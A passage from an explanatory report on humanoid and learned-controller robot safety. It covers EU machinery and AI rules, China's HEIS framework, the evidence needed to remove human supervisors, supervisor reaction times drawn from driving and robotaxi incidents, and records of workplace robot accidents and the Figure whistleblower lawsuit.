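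A humanoid could carry a CE mark, which indicates compliance with EU requirements, before ISO publishes its standard for balancing robots. Agility expects Digit 5 to have the mark. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers without a recognised standard must still base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and should also consider the latest science and technology to avoid liability.

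Several of the regulation's requirements are difficult for humanoids:

- A loss of power or of the network connection must not create a hazardous situation, and no moving part may fall.
- The machine must be stable enough not to overturn or fall. If its shape doesn't make it stable, it needs a means of anchorage.
- Protection against contact must suit people who share a space with the machine or interact with it.

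The stability requirement, if taken literally, is hard to reconcile with a walking robot, since anchoring it would defeat its purpose. But the European Union wants assessors to apply the requirements with discernment and consider the state of the art. Until a standard defines how rare or gentle a fall has to be, two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same humanoid.

The regulation covers the learned controller mainly through the manufacturer's risk assessment, which must include software updates the manufacturer already plans and risks from behaviour that is meant to change over time. CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, explains that if a machine has self-evolving behaviour, the assessment must consider where the machine will move and what tasks it will perform after sale. The machine must also store data on its safety software's decisions.

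An update that the manufacturer did not foresee counts as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and people then need significant new protection. Whoever made the change must carry out a new assessment. A factory that retrains a robot to carry sharp metal parts instead of plastic bins could therefore take on the legal duties of a manufacturer. A planned monthly update does not necessarily require a new assessment, even though it resets the statistical count, but the manufacturer has to judge whether the original assessment still covers the new version.

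Home robots may be harder to classify. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use, such as washing machines with Wi-Fi, if they fall under other EU laws. The maker of a home humanoid might argue that its robot is also a household appliance, although the robot could hurt people in ways that a washing machine can't.

### Learned safety functions in Europe

The rules are stricter for safety components that use self-evolving machine learning, which need the independent assessment mentioned earlier. The regulation's reasons include these systems' dependence on data and the difficulty of seeing how they work. If a supplier has such a component independently assessed and sells it separately, a robot maker does not need another third-party certificate just for installing it.

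The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour" in technical terms, as Cristal Standards' *Distribution Warehouse With Automated Guided Vehicles And Robots Working On Conveyor Belt* (2025) points out. The regulation exempts software that can't learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions. A person detector trained before sale and then left unchanged doesn't clearly fit either description, because it no longer learns but nobody programmed its rules by hand. A manufacturer that relies on one to protect people would be wise to get an independent assessment, because the same concerns about data and opacity apply.

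A separate EU law, the AI Act, sets rules for high-risk AI. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) stopped most of the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery, including robots, from 27 July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will reflect the AI Act's rules, such as those on training data, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

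A robot sold in 2027 will have to meet the new machinery regulation, but probably not yet the detailed AI requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the requirements for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The August 2027 date in Robot Today is outdated. Rules for AI systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as some systems for managing workers, start on 2 December 2027. A robot that only carries bins would not obviously fall into that group.

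The future requirements could also apply to a learned controller that isn't meant to protect anyone. The amended AI Act does not count AI used only for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience as a safety component, but it does count an AI system whose malfunction would endanger health and safety. The controller of a heavy humanoid could easily be such a system.

Even then, a safety component counts as high-risk only if the product also needs an independent assessment. A robot with a learned controller and a conventional scanner might not need one. If its maker replaced the scanner with a learned person detector, the robot would probably need one, and the controller might become high-risk too. This reading follows from the wording, but regulators and courts have not yet tested it on robots.

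Technical standards for these rules are also late. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management.

### China's standards for humanoids

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a framework of standards for humanoids and other AI-controlled robots on 28 February 2026. Robot Today reports that more than 120 research institutions, companies and users worked on it, including the robot makers Unitree and AgiBot. The framework, known as HEIS, has six parts covering common terms, computing and AI, robot components, complete machines, safety and ethics, and applications.

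HEIS regulates the learned controller more directly than ISO 10218 does. It includes specifications for vision-language-action models and covers their data from collection through training to use. It also grades robots on a five-level scale of intelligence, and a robot keeps its grade wherever it works. The US standard requires an assessment of each application, so a Chinese humanoid with a high grade would still need a full assessment in an American factory.

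Rules on training data could expose problems that a test of the stop button would miss. But an intelligence grade is a poor reason to lift a restriction on robots near people, because a very capable robot can still be heavy, fall over or fail in unfamiliar light. Assessing each application is slower, but it gives a better idea of the risk to the people who will be there.

The table compares the main rules as they stood in December 2026.

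| Rule | Status | The learned controller | Safety functions and hazards | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 and its US version | Published | No rules on training | Explicit requirements for safety functions | Walking and falling |
| ISO 13482 revision | In final approval in May 2026 | Guidance mentions wrong autonomous decisions | Risk assessment for personal care robots | Binding tests of how people and robots affect each other |
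| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | Covers robots that travel autonomously | Hazards of balancing robots at work | Homes and robots that only an operator drives |
| EU machinery regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment must cover planned updates | Independent assessment of self-evolving safety functions | How rare or gentle a fall must be |
| EU AI requirements for machinery | Due by 2 August 2028 | May apply if a malfunction would endanger people | Will apply to high-risk safety components | Exact wording |
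| China's HEIS | Released 28 February 2026 | Covers VLAs and their training data | Includes functional safety | Its grades have no standing in the US system |

None of these rules sets how many supervised hours a robot must complete before it may work alone, so developers have to choose a number and justify it.

### Conditions for removing the supervisor

Suppose a one-armed robot on a stable wheeled base moves plastic bins in a warehouse aisle while a supervisor watches with a stop button in hand. Its developer wants it to work among trained staff without the supervisor, and will accept at most one dangerous contact in 10 million hours. Proving from operating hours alone that the robot meets this limit would take 30 million hours.

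An independent stop makes the task much easier, because a dangerous contact then requires two failures:

rate of dangerous contacts = rate of dangerous movements × probability that the stop fails

If the controller makes a dangerous movement less than once every 1,000 hours, and the stop fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a dangerous movement will go unstopped less than once every 10 million hours. By the rule of three, to show both rates, the developer needs 3,000 hours without a dangerous movement and 30,000 stops without a failure. Ten robots working ten hours a day would complete the hours in 30 days, and a test rig that triggered the stop every 30 seconds would complete the stops in 250 hours.

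Each of these bounds has 95% confidence, so the developer can be at least 90% confident that both hold. The multiplication also assumes that the stop doesn't tend to fail in the same situations as the controller. If a stack of bins hides a worker from both the camera and the safety scanner, the real risk is higher than the calculated risk.

The developer could use these conditions:

1. The developer writes down exactly what the robot may do alone, including the task, the objects, the aisle, the top speed, the people who may be present and the version of the controller.
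2. The final stop uses a scanner, safety controller and brakes without machine learning, and data on these parts show that it reaches PL d. The 30,000 test stops include the heaviest load, worn brakes and people approaching from different directions.
3. The robot completes 3,000 supervised hours while staff use the aisle normally. Hours in an empty aisle don't count.
4. Every time the supervisor or the safety stop has to prevent a possible injury, it counts as a dangerous movement. Someone outside the development team reviews the recordings, including those in which nobody stepped in. If there is one dangerous movement, the required total rises to 4,700 hours, and the developer sets this rule before the trial starts.
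5. The supervisor leaves, but the speed and force limits, the automatic stop and the staff's emergency stop buttons stay.
6. After retraining, the developer tests the new controller on recorded close calls, checks that it works properly with the safety stop, and repeats the supervised hours. At each new site, the robot first works 300 hours under supervision, which can rule out dangers that occur there more than once every 100 hours.
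7. The supervisor returns after any missed stop or any contact above the force limits, and stays until the developer has found the cause and tested a repair.

These conditions would slow updates down. Developers could reduce the delay by testing a new controller under supervision on some robots while the others keep the old one. They could also accept weaker evidence for a robot that can do little harm. If the worst likely contact were a light bruise, a limit of one in 100,000 hours might be reasonable. Developers could show this with 300 clean hours, which would support a rate of one in 100 hours, and 3,000 successful stops, which would support a failure probability of one in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives one in 100,000 hours.

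Lifting a restriction on a humanoid requires more evidence, because the robot can fall even when its stop function works perfectly. Suppose that it falls once every 1,000 hours and that someone is within falling distance 1% of the time. It would then fall near a person once every 100,000 hours, which is 100 times as often as the limit for the wheeled robot. Its developer would have to make falls much rarer, or show that the robot reliably sits down before anyone comes close.

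## Whether a human supervisor can step in in time

The conditions for the warehouse robot depend on a supervisor who notices dangerous movements and stops them. Supporters of supervised control think an attentive person can do this. Those who prefer caps or an independent safety layer think people are too slow and too easily distracted to be the last safeguard. Whether a supervisor can step in in time depends mostly on how quickly a mistake can hurt someone.

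### How far an arm moves before it stops

A robot keeps moving while its supervisor reacts, while a remote link carries the picture and the command, and while it brakes. If it brakes evenly from speed v, it travels:

distance = v × (reaction time + link delay + braking time ÷ 2)

Suppose the supervisor reacts in 1 second and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop. At 1 m/s, the arm moves 1 m before it starts to brake and another 0.15 m while braking. At 250 mm/s, it moves about 0.3 m in total.

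A remote supervisor sees the video late, and the stop command takes time to travel back. Waymo, a US robotaxi company, reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its helpers in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. If the delay is the same in both directions, the round trip adds about 0.3 seconds for helpers in the United States and 0.5 seconds for those abroad.

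| What triggers the stop | Distance at 1 m/s | Distance at 250 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic system that reacts in 0.1 seconds | 0.25 m | 0.06 m |
| Supervisor beside the robot | 1.15 m | 0.29 m |
| Remote supervisor, 150 ms each way | 1.45 m | 0.36 m |
| Remote supervisor, 250 ms each way | 1.65 m | 0.41 m |

In the earlier separation example, an automatic stop needed about 1.1 m between the robot and someone walking towards it. If a supervisor has to trigger the stop, the required distance grows to about 3.4 m, mainly because the person walks 2.1 m while the supervisor reacts.

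Tasks that involve contact leave a supervisor far less room to stop the robot. Suppose a gripper holding a cup is 10 cm from someone's fingers when the robot starts to make an error. A supervisor beside the robot can stop it in time only if the gripper is moving at 87 mm/s or less. For a remote supervisor with the longer delay, the limit is 61 mm/s.

Once the robot touches someone, the supervisor can only limit how hard it pushes. With the hand stiffness used earlier, the force on a trapped hand reaches the 140 N limit after less than 2 mm of compression. A stiff gripper moving at 10 mm/s compresses the hand that far in about 0.2 seconds. No supervisor can react that fast, so the robot has to limit its own force.

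### Taking over from an automated car

One second is an optimistic reaction time. The largest body of evidence comes from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after an alarm or a visible danger.

Across 520 experimental conditions, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from an automated car, with averages for single conditions ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the most urgent situations, where a collision was at most eight seconds away or drivers had to respond as fast as possible, the average was 2.25 seconds. A robot arm moving at 1 m/s would travel 2.25 m before a supervisor who took that long intervened.

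Some of the differences suggest how to help a supervisor. Drivers holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Drivers were 1.00 second faster the second time they took over. In a smaller set of studies, drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster with an alarm they could hear or feel than with one they could only see.

*Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), a co-author's later presentation, warns that these figures are group averages, so individuals may have taken much longer, and that collisions come from the outliers. The analysis also measured how soon drivers acted but not how well. Drivers who take over faster tend to brake and swerve harder, partly because the same emergencies require both a fast response and a hard manoeuvre.

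A supervisor with a thumb on the stop button should be faster than a driver who has to find the wheel and pedals. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. A one-second reaction is therefore realistic for someone who is ready and sees an unmistakable signal. But a robot arm reaching for the wrong object gives no such signal, so the supervisor first has to realise that the movement is a mistake.

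### Staying alert

Watching for rare events is tiring. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour than during it. Supervising a robot that seldom fails is a similar task, and it gets harder as the controller improves.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how badly this can go. An Uber test car was driving itself at about 45 mph (20 m/s) with one operator in the driver's seat. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, she spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. The crash then unfolded as follows:

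1. About 6 seconds before impact, the operator looked down again.
2. At 5.6 seconds, the car's sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it could not predict her path.
3. At 1.2 seconds, the software recognised an emergency. It then held back the brakes for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms, and gave the operator no warning.
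4. At about 1 second, the operator looked up.
5. At 0.2 seconds, an alert sounded and the software started to slow the car gently.
6. At 0.02 seconds, the operator began to steer. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that blaming the operator misses the point, because a loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine runs of the same route.

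Green's objection is more useful to anyone designing a robot trial, because a company can't rely on hiring people who never get bored. Uber had made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency, but it had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, removed the second operator, and rarely checked the recordings that would have revealed the operator's distraction.

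The software's limit on braking was 7 m/s². If the car had braked at that limit as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would have hit the woman at under 20 mph. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and the factory-fitted braking, and began to monitor operators' attention in real time.

### Watching several robots

A person who supervises several robots has to leave most of them unwatched at any moment. If the supervisor looks at five robots in turn for two seconds each, every robot goes unwatched for eight seconds at a time. At 250 mm/s, a robot can move 2 m before the supervisor looks back.

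Supervisors also give attention to robots that don't need it. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that people predict a robot's path with a mental model of how it moves. Someone who thinks a robot turns more slowly than it does will step in even though the robot could still avoid the obstacle.

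The researchers recorded where supervisors stepped in and worked out which belief about the robots' turning ability best explained those points. The robots then steered away from obstacles early enough to satisfy a supervisor with that belief. In a user study, this reduced needless interventions compared with an ordinary safety controller (p = 0.0328, so chance alone would produce such a result about 3% of the time).

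Robots that move as people expect are easier to supervise, which is a good reason to prefer predictable movements to slightly faster ones. But the model assumes that the supervisor always steps in before the robot is in real danger. That is doubtful for a learned controller, whose mistakes may be unlike any the supervisor has seen.

### Remote helpers for robotaxis

Robotaxis are the largest test so far of remote supervision around the public. Waymo has about 70 helpers on duty for some 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The helpers answer queries from the cars and suggest what to do, but they don't drive.

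Remote supervision of driverless cars can work only because the cars handle emergencies themselves. In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica, California, ran into the road from between two cars. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit the child, who had minor injuries. A remote helper in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. If the car had waited for a helper who took 1 second to react, over a link with a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, it would have travelled about 10 m before braking.

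A helper can also overrule a correct decision. That same month, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a helper a message asking whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The helper answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out, though nobody was hurt.

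Seven robotaxi and self-driving truck companies assured a US senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites the school bus incident as a reason to doubt this. Human error was only part of Waymo's trouble with school buses. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the US road-safety regulator is examining whether a 2025 software fix worked, because most of the incidents came after it.

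Tesla lets remote operators drive its robotaxis at up to 10 mph. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* counts five collisions under remote control among 36 incident reports. In July 2025, an operator drove a stuck car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, a remotely driven car hit a construction barrier at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was in the car both times. Two collisions in August 2026, one with a parked car and one with a rubbish container, happened at about 1 mph or less.

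Electrek (2026) noticed that in each of the first three crashes, the car got stuck, a person took over remotely, and that person then hit something. This doesn't prove that remote operators drive worse than the software, because they take over in awkward places where the software is already stuck. Tesla also doesn't disclose how often operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate their crash rate. The crashes do show that handing control to a person doesn't guarantee safety, even at walking pace.

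Delay may be part of the problem. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 m in that time. Tesla gave no figures, but the companies that answered reported average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and one reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds.

Robot operators face the same difficulty. When the delay is long, they tend to move the robot a little, wait for the picture to catch up and then move it again. This is slow but safe if nothing else is moving, and it doesn't help when a child runs up to the robot. Darvish and colleagues mention that sensors on an operator's muscles could anticipate the operator's movements, but this would save only a few milliseconds.

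### From roads to rooms

An indoor robot may move at 250 mm/s, 80 times slower than the Uber car, but people are also much closer to it, so a supervisor may have no more time to step in. At that speed, a gripper reaches a hand 25 cm away in one second, the same time a car at 20 m/s takes to reach someone 20 m away.

The evidence about boredom and distraction should apply well to robot supervisors, since it concerns people more than machines. The take-over times are less applicable because only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and most of the drivers received an alarm, which a robot's supervisor may not get. Drivers can also see from lane markings and a familiar road when the car is going wrong. A robot arm's errors can be harder to spot, since its elbow can hit someone while its gripper follows a sensible path.

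Comparable measurements with physical robots are scarce. In the trials by Mohnot and colleagues, an operator pressed the emergency stop when a humanoid thrashed near a basketball. A person can recognise a failure that obvious, but the trials were not designed to test whether the stop would have come soon enough to protect someone standing where the ball was.

Self-driving cars also have a simpler fallback when supervision fails. The senator's office reports that companies often design them to pull over if they can't reach a helper in time. A wheeled robot can similarly stop where it is, but a robot that has to balance can fail to stop safely.

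### When the stop itself is dangerous

Because a two-legged robot falls without power, it needs a controlled stop, which takes time and floor space. A simple model treats the walking robot as a weight on top of a stiff, weightless leg. To come to rest in one step, the robot has to put its foot ahead of its centre of mass by:

distance = v × √(z ÷ g)

Here z is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If z is 0.9 m, a robot walking at 1 m/s has to step about 30 cm ahead to stop. If a box or someone's foot is in that spot, the robot must step elsewhere or risk falling. At 250 mm/s, the step is only about 8 cm, so walking slowly near people makes a controlled stop much easier.

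A supervisor can do little about a fall that has already begun. In the typical fall Wen describes, a supervisor who notices the first slip immediately and takes 1 second to react has 0.2 seconds left before the robot lurches sideways. If the stop button cuts the power, pressing it also ends the robot's attempt to recover.

Supervisors can stop an arm on a bench whenever they are in doubt, because a false alarm causes only a short delay. Those who know that a humanoid can fall when its power is cut have a reason to hesitate, since a false alarm could cause the accident they fear. Developers should therefore give supervisors of humanoids a separate button that makes the robot stand still or sit down, and reserve the power cut for when nobody is within falling distance or the robot is already doing something more dangerous than falling.

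Stopping can cause harm even with a fixed arm. The brakes may keep a hand trapped, and an abrupt halt can throw hot coffee out of a cup the arm is carrying. The person who stops the robot also needs to know how to release the arm.

### What supervisors do well

Most of this evidence concerns emergencies that last a second or two, but many mistakes take longer, such as carrying a bin towards the wrong aisle or walking towards a stove with a plastic bowl. Zhang and colleagues cite one review that considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and another that found 10 seconds adequate. A robot moving at 250 mm/s covers 2.5 m in 10 seconds, so a supervisor who gets a clear warning can often correct this kind of mistake before the robot is near anyone.

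People are also good at deciding which tasks a robot should attempt, and taking a few extra seconds over that decision does no harm. In AutoRT, the teleoperators rejected the unsafe or impossible tasks that the language model had not filtered out.

Restarting the robot is another job that suits a human supervisor. After a stop, someone has to check whether a hand is trapped, whether anything has fallen, and why the robot stopped. In the trials with electrical switches, for example, the arm froze and needed the operator's help to move again.

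The school bus incident in Austin shows the risk in this arrangement. A helper who has a poor view or answers too quickly can restart a machine that was right to stop. A robot should need a person's approval to restart, but that approval shouldn't override a safety sensor that still detects someone in the way.

### Which duties need an automatic stop

The division depends on the time between the first sign of trouble and possible harm. The 3-second and 10-second limits below are rough because they come from driving and some people react much more slowly than average.

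| Duty | Who or what should carry it out | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing or refusing a task | Person | The person can see who and what is nearby |
| Correcting a mistake that takes over 10 seconds to cause harm | Person, on site or remote | A sound or vibration warns them, and the robot stops if the link fails |
| Correcting a mistake that takes 3 to 10 seconds | Attentive person beside the robot | An automatic stop acts if they don't |
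| Stopping when someone may be hit within 3 seconds | Automatic stop | It doesn't depend on the learned controller |
| Limiting force on a trapped or touched body part | Automatic force limit | It works without a command from outside |
| Keeping balance or controlling a fall | Robot's own controller | People stay out of falling distance until it is reliable |
| Restarting after a stop | Person | The safety sensors no longer detect anyone in danger |

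Robots should still have a stop button within a person's reach, because automatic stops can fail. In the warehouse example, the automatic stop reduced dangerous contacts by a factor of 10,000. A supervisor who caught nine in ten of the dangerous movements it missed would reduce contacts by a further factor of ten. This is worthwhile, but without the automatic stop, the same supervisor would let through one dangerous movement in ten.

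## What accidents and near misses show

Supervisors and automatic stops would matter less if learned controllers made fewer dangerous movements than scripts and remote operators do. Accident records provide little evidence of whether this is true, because most concern factory robots with fixed programs, and reports about humanoids rarely identify what was controlling the robot.

### Deaths at work in the United States

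The most detailed US count comes from NIOSH, the federal institute for research on workplace safety. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national register of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each description. The search found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them (78%), a robot moving under its own power made contact with the worker. Stationary robots were involved in 34 deaths and mobile robots in seven.

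At least 24 of the 41 workers died while someone was doing maintenance on the robot. In 12 cases, the job was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Such jobs bring people within reach of a robot that has stopped but still has power. Layne describes one worker who was on top of a robot looking for tools when the moulding machine began its next cycle. Another was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it restarted and crushed the worker.

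The number of people who died inside guarded areas is less clear. Ten descriptions (24.4%) mention a cell, cage or curtain, but not all ten workers were necessarily inside one, and other descriptions may have left out a fence. Layne treats the figures for both maintenance and guarding as lower bounds. Maintenance appears in 42% of the descriptions up to 2004 and in 73% of the later ones, but the later descriptions are also more detailed, so the accidents themselves may not have changed.

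Even the total number of deaths is uncertain. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) gives an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, which is 20 more than Layne's count despite covering two fewer years. Layne doesn't explain the difference, but thinks the search may have missed some deaths. Layne's count is also getting old, though NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024), an overview updated in October 2026, still cites the study.

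Most of these deaths appear to have involved traditional industrial robots, so robots can kill people even without learned controllers. The maintenance cases show that a fence can't protect workers who have to go inside it. Layne recommends shutting off all power and locking the switch (lockout) so that nobody can restart the machine while workers are inside. This suits an arm bolted to the floor better than a humanoid that falls without power.

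### Injuries that people survived

US employers must tell OSHA when an employee is hospitalized or loses an eye or part of a limb in an accident at work. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures to the legs and feet. The paper recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, which is harder than detecting a whole person.

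*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, includes much milder injuries. Three reviewers read 2,399 possible claims and confirmed 1,076 as robot-related. About 85% of these involved only medical care or at most seven days off work. Six were for permanent total disability and one was for a death.

Many of these injuries had causes other than a robot hitting someone. In 445 claims (41%), an object or piece of equipment struck or trapped the worker. In another 165, the worker bumped into something, and 222 involved overexertion, such as straining a muscle while lifting parts. The robot was powered in 522 cases and unpowered in 202, and the reviewers couldn't tell in the rest.

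The reviewers identified a caged robot in 150 claims (13.9%) and an uncaged one in 336 (31.2%). The other 590 descriptions lacked enough detail to tell. These counts don't show how the risks of working with and without a cage compare, because nobody knows how many of Ohio's robots had cages or how long people spent near each kind. The unclear claims could also include enough caged robots to reverse the ratio.

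The study also classifies 75.7% of the claims as collaborative, a category that covers applications such as assembly, handling and welding. The claims go back to 2001, when robot arms designed to share a workspace were still rare, so the figure does not measure how many injuries involved robots designed to work safely beside people.

Claims fell by 51% over the period, and those from manufacturing fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, especially if the number of robots was growing. But the pandemic disrupted factory work in the final year, and the data do not include hours of exposure.

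Other countries have similar records. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. None of these studies compares learned controllers with scripted ones.

### Humanoids at shows and restaurants

Most public evidence about humanoid accidents starts with a video. Two videos of Unitree's H1 humanoid spread widely in 2025. In the first, from February, a robot at a festival in China lurched towards spectators behind a barrier before staff pulled it back. In the second, from May, a robot hanging from a small crane thrashed its arms and legs while two people stood nearby. Neither incident led to a confirmed report of an injury.

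The May video may show a balancing program responding to the robot's feet being off the ground. Such a program relies on its corrections pushing against the ground. In the air, they have little effect, so the program may keep making larger ones. This would be a failure of learned control if the program was trained, but a hand-written program could fail in the same way.

Another incident that drew attention in 2026 took place at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, where a humanoid robot kicked a child during a martial-arts show, according to the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat. Official accounts cited by the site say the child was not seriously hurt and the show stopped immediately. The robot may have been following a choreographed routine. If so, it may have moved as planned, and the mistake was to let a child come within reach.

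The other incident happened at a Haidilao restaurant in California. Kikar HaShabbat reports that a service robot began to move uncontrollably, hit a table and sent dishes and food flying towards diners. Mint describes a humanoid dancing uncontrollably. Neither account mentions an injury or identifies the controller. The robot may have malfunctioned, or someone may have started an ordinary dance routine too close to a table.

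These two accounts are also not fully independent, because Kikar HaShabbat draws on the Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished. They are enough to establish that the incidents were reported, but not what caused them. Even the explanation for the Neura humanoid's fall on stage came from a company with equipment on the robot.

### The lawsuit against Figure

The most serious public claims about a humanoid come from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety. He sued the company on 21 November 2025 in a federal court in northern California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. Figure denies the allegations.

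Mike Kalil's blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) describes the complaint in detail. Gruendel had more than 20 years of experience in robot safety when he started at Figure in October 2024. He says he found inadequate safety procedures and no proper system for reporting incidents or assessing risks. His concern grew when Figure turned from factories to homes, because its robots could exert extreme force and could not reliably detect people.

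Gruendel alleges that impact tests on the Figure 02 robot confirmed the danger. According to the complaint, quoted in Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, the robot moved at "super-human speed" and its impacts measured 20 times the threshold of pain. Gruendel estimated the force at more than twice what is needed to fracture an adult's skull.

Neither Landymore nor Mike Kalil gives the force in newtons, says which part of the robot struck the target, or explains how Gruendel measured the impact. These details matter because a fist produces a higher peak force when it hits a rigid plate than when it hits a head that can move. Factory arms can break bones too, and the tests measured only how hard this robot can hit, not how often it would hit someone by mistake.

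The complaint also describes two near misses. In one, a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee when it punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the stainless-steel door. In the other, a robot came within two feet (60 cm) of kicking a person in the head. These accounts, if accurate, show a real danger even though nobody was hurt, but they don't establish whether a learned controller, a script or a remote operator was moving the robot.

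According to Gruendel, employees stood near the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops. He says that Figure dropped work on certifying the emergency stop, and that its chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, had a safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked. Gruendel set up an anonymous survey on injuries and near misses, but some employees reported their concerns directly to him. His weekly safety meetings with the chief executive, Brett Adcock, gradually became quarterly.

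Gruendel also alleges that Figure presented a safety plan he had prepared to two prospective investors, and that the plan contributed to their decision to invest. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls* that Gruendel had warned executives not to downgrade the plan. Gruendel claims that Figure "gutted" it in the same month it closed a large funding round, which he believed could mislead investors and amount to fraud.

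Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025. He says the company cited a change in business direction, although he had recently received a raise and a review on 29 July that praised his "continued growth and impact". A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had fired him for poor performance and would disprove his "falsehoods" in court.

DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that Gruendel relies on California laws that protect employees who report safety problems. One presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, but the employer can rebut that presumption. Another protects employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation of the law. Gruendel could therefore win even if the robots were safer than he thought, and Figure could win by proving that he performed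 poorly, even if the robots were dangerous.

The case had not led to a publicly reported ruling or settlement by early December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Adcock from that month, still lists the lawsuit among the things to know about him. The claims about Figure's robots remain allegations, but many should be possible to check. The impact tests should have produced measurements, the investors received a presentation, and someone may have kept or photographed the refrigerator door.

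### What the incidents have in common

The table brings together the humanoid incidents. "Unknown" in the second column means that the accounts don't identify the controller.

| Incident | Controller | Barriers | Who was hurt | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree H1 at a festival in China, February 2025 | Unknown | Crowd barrier | Nobody, as far as is known | Video without a published investigation |
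| Unitree H1 hanging from a crane, May 2025 | Unknown | A tether, but none visible around the robot | Nobody, as far as is known | Video without a published investigation |
| Figure robot and refrigerator, by September 2025 | Unknown | Gruendel alleges that required barriers were missing at Figure | Nobody | Allegation in a lawsuit, which Figure denies |
| Figure robot's near-kick, by September 2025 | Unknown | As above | Nobody | Allegation in a lawsuit, which Figure denies |
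| Martial-arts show in Xinjiang, reported in 2026 | Unknown | None mentioned | A child, not seriously | Second-hand press report citing official accounts |
| Restaurant in California, reported in 2026 | Unknown | None mentioned | No injury mentioned | Two brief press reports, not fully independent |

In most of these cases, and in most of the deaths Layne counted, a powerful machine made a movement that someone nearby did not expect. This supports measures that work with any controller, such as keeping people out of reach, limiting speed and force, and cutting the power before maintenance.

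The records don't show whether learned control makes such movements more common. Those who want to keep it away from people can cite its failures in untested situations. Opponents of that restriction can point out that robots with fixed programs have caused most of the known deaths, but those robots have also done most of the work, so they would have caused most of the deaths even if they were safer per hour.

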